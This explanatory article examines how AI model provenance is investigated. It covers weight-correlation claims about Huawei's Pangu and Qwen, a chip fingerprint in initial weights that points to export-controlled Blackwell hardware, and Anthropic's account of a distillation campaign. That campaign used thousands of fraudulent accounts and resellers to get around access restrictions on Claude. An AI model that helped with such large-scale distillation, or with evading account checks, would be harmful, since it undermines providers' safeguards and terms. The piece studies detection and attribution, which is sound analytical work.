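Mensch didn't explain what the watermark was or whether it had helped to identify the customer, so the episode doesn't show that watermarks can trace leaks. Comparing weights may also leave the main question open. Here, a good test could have linked miqu to Llama 2, but many developers had built models from Llama 2, and the dispute was about which of them had made miqu.

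### Did Huawei build Pangu from Qwen?

Nobody made a comparable admission in the dispute over Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Huawei published its weights in mid-2025 and said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. A developer can turn a smaller model into a larger one by duplicating some of its parts and then training it further.

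HonestAGI's main statistic was simple. For each layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices, which measures how widely the weights vary. This gave a sequence of numbers for each type of matrix, with one number per layer. If *a*ₗ and *b*ₗ are the values for layer *l* in the two models, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages, the correlation between the sequences is:

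*r* = Σ(*a*ₗ − *ā*)(*b*ₗ − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₗ − *ā*)² × Σ(*b*ₗ − *b̄*)²]

HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen, where 1 would mean that the sequences rise and fall in exact proportion. Shuffling the weights within a matrix is an easy way to disguise copying, but it doesn't change their standard deviation. However, the standard deviation discards nearly all the information about the weights, because it reduces the roughly 26 million in a single Qwen2.5-14B query matrix to one number.

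A high correlation can easily arise without copying. Suppose the standard deviations in five layers of one model are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those in an unrelated model are 1, 3, 4, 4 and 6. Their correlation is 0.96 because both sequences rise with depth. If common training methods make weights vary more in later layers, many independent models will show the same pattern.

The accusation therefore depended on its control group, which critics quickly challenged. They ran the same calculation on other pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying, and some also scored above 0.8. Pangu and Qwen still scored higher, at 0.927, but a few comparisons can't show how often independent models would score that high. Zeng and colleagues later warned against relying on this kind of statistic.

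Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. Critics had also found Alibaba copyright notices in Pangu's published code, and the lab replied that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. The notices are good evidence that Huawei reused code but little evidence of where the weights came from, since developers often build new models using other people's code.

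An anonymous author who claimed to have worked on Pangu then alleged that a team at Huawei had copied rival models under pressure to produce results. The allegation, if true, would be much stronger evidence than the correlation, but nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity or account. Alibaba did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about the original accusation.

The claim remains unproven. Both models' weights are public, so investigators can compare the attention matrices directly, using methods that preserve much more information than HonestAGI's statistic and have better control groups.

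### When the developer has disclosed the answer

In its August 2026 lineage study, Cisco could check its similarity scores against Nvidia's account of which Nemotron models it had built from Qwen. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the closest matches to those Nemotrons, compared with 12.0% of all models in the catalogue.

Suppose an investigator initially thinks a model is equally likely to descend from Qwen or not, and suppose models unrelated to Qwen match it in proportion to its share of the catalogue. A close match to Qwen then raises the probability of descent from 50% to 0.209 / (0.209 + 0.120), or about 64%. That would justify asking the developer questions, but not accusing it of copying.

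In *Models Don't Have Passports*, Cisco argues that labels such as "US-developed" identify a model's publisher but not everything the model was derived from. It proposes describing a model's origins as a graph that can include base weights, training data, merged models and distillation teachers. A graph describes origins better than a single country does, and it fits miqu well. But Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that a model's ancestry is a risk they need to investigate.

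### Traces of the chips that started a model

Weights can also preserve evidence about hardware. In November 2026, a research group led by Will DePue reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips in six openly released Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Companies need a US licence to export Blackwell chips to China. The group published its findings in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

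The method relies on how software creates a model's starting weights. A pseudorandom number generator calculates these random-looking weights from a number called a seed. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a chip divides this work among many parallel threads. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers and writes them into the list of weights at regular intervals. The interval equals the total number of threads, which in a large enough job is 2,048 times the number of processing units on the chip.

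| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 SXM, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | 152 | 311,296 |

The same seed therefore produces different arrangements on different chips. If we count weights and threads from zero, a B200 fills weight 300,000 with the first number from thread 300,000. A Hopper chip has only 270,336 threads, and each has already written one number, so it fills that weight with the second number from thread 29,664.

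Training then changes most of the weights, but some barely move, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training data. Others keep a weak statistical relationship to their starting values. Unemployment Labs searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced these traces, then tested the result on weights it had left out of the search.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Matching Blackwell chips | Match checked on physical chips | AMD alternative |
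|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | B200 or B300 | Yes | Excluded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | GB200 or GB300 | No | Very unlikely |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | B200 or B300 | No | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | GB200 or GB300 | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October | GB200 or GB300 | No | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro (Moonshot) | November | GB200 or GB300 | No | Very unlikely |

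The six results are not completely independent, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs thinks K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training.

The matches are very unlikely to be coincidental. The search covered about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some would match fairly well by luck. The researchers measured each match in standard deviations above what unrelated numbers would produce, and expected the best accidental match to reach about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

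The method's results also matched the developers' disclosures for all 24 models it was checked on whose hardware was public. By the calculation used earlier for weight comparisons, 24 perfect results rule out only error rates above about 12%. But the method gave varied answers for Chinese models, which makes a general bias towards Blackwell less likely. The newest models it could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. It found no Nvidia trace in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on other chips.

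A more serious problem is that another chip can produce the same pattern. Unemployment Labs confirmed that AMD's MI300X reproduces the Blackwell layouts when configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To distinguish the two manufacturers, the researchers looked at tiny differences in how Nvidia and AMD chips perform one calculation. The chips would give different results for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model's weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none.

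This test was inconclusive for the other five models. The researchers consider AMD hardware very unlikely for those because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on how developers normally behave rather than on evidence from the weights. AMD's MI300X is also subject to US export restrictions, so using it would still have involved restricted hardware.

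### From starting weights to a broken law

The traces show which hardware created the starting weights. Creating those weights takes far less work than training, and a developer could do it on one system and train on another. A single model can also contain traces of more than one kind of hardware. Most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code comes from weights created on Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

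Unemployment Labs acknowledges that its evidence supports, but doesn't prove, the conclusion that the developers also trained the models on Blackwell. In its list of main findings, however, it goes further than the evidence and says the six models read as "Blackwell-trained". So does the Tom's Hardware headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

The report estimates how many chips each training run would have needed. If a model uses *P* parameters for each token and trains on *D* tokens, the total work is about 6*PD* calculations. Dividing by the speed *F* of one chip, the time *t* and an assumed efficiency of 35% gives:

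Number of chips ≈ 6*PD* / (0.35 × *F* × *t*)

The best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 chips, with a plausible range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. But the estimates for the newer models assume training on Blackwell, so they can't be used as evidence of it.

Even proof that a model was trained on Blackwell chips would not show that anyone had broken the law, because the chips may have been outside China. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that US controls restrict where companies ship a chip, "not who uses it". A Chinese developer can, for example, rent chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre. Unemployment Labs says that its findings don't establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them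 or whether anyone violated export controls.

Other evidence does concern location, but it is contested. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in mid-2026 that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the idea far-fetched.

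Two days before the fingerprint study appeared, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the rental doesn't explain the traces in Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, because B300 chips have 148 processing units and those models match a layout with 152. The deal also looks too small, since at eight chips per server, a common number, it would have supplied only 256 chips.

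The documents and the fingerprints may therefore both be right but concern different chips. That both involve Moonshot and Blackwell is not enough to treat either as confirmation of the other.

The developers released these models before Unemployment Labs published its method, so they had little reason to hide the traces. That makes the existing results more credible, but the method may reveal less about future models. Like other weight-based fingerprints, it still needs to be tested against developers who know about it.

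### Accusations of distillation

Many of the same Chinese companies have also faced accusations of training on American models' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers to get around this restriction.

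| Accused company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers, shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators and timing that matched its public product plans |

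Anthropic also relied on IP addresses and, in some cases, on reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. All of this evidence came from accounts and network records, and Anthropic cites no test of the accused companies' models. It uses the term "behavioral fingerprinting" for systems that recognise suspicious patterns in customers' requests.

Account records can show who sent the requests, which a model's outputs usually can't. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Training on chatbot text collected from the internet could make a model sound like Claude, but it couldn't explain that shift in traffic.

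The content of the requests is also some evidence of their purpose. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria. Both can produce useful training material. Even DeepSeek's share of the requests, by far the smallest, was larger than the 100,000 examples that Sander and colleagues generated for their fine-tuning experiments.

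The records can't show what a company did with the answers. It might collect millions of them and use only a few, or use them to evaluate its own model. Attribution is also harder when customers go through resellers. Anthropic found that one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so knowing that an account belongs to the network doesn't identify the person using it.

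Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it presented the accusations as an argument for keeping export controls, which it supports. This is a good reason to want an independent check, though it doesn't make the claims false.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In its announcement, Anthropic accused them of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, while Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of "corporate law". Anthropic said it would respond by improving detection, tightening account checks, sharing information with other companies and making its outputs less useful for distillation.

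US officials have made similar accusations. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports an official's claim that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips and that the model probably also relied on distillation. In July 2026, a White House official said Moonshot had used both banned chips and distillation to build Kimi K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

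The Blackwell study later gave some technical support to the claims about chips, but it has no bearing on distillation, because a model's starting weights exist before it has learned from anyone's outputs.

The best available evidence from the models themselves is their writing style. Ko and colleagues' classifier attributed nearly all of a MiniMax model's texts to Claude, which fits Anthropic's claim that MiniMax was by far the heaviest user. It attributed most of a DeepSeek model's texts to GPT, which doesn't support the accusation against DeepSeek but doesn't rule it out either, because the classifier could assign each text to only one family, and a model trained on outputs from both GPT and Claude might resemble GPT more.
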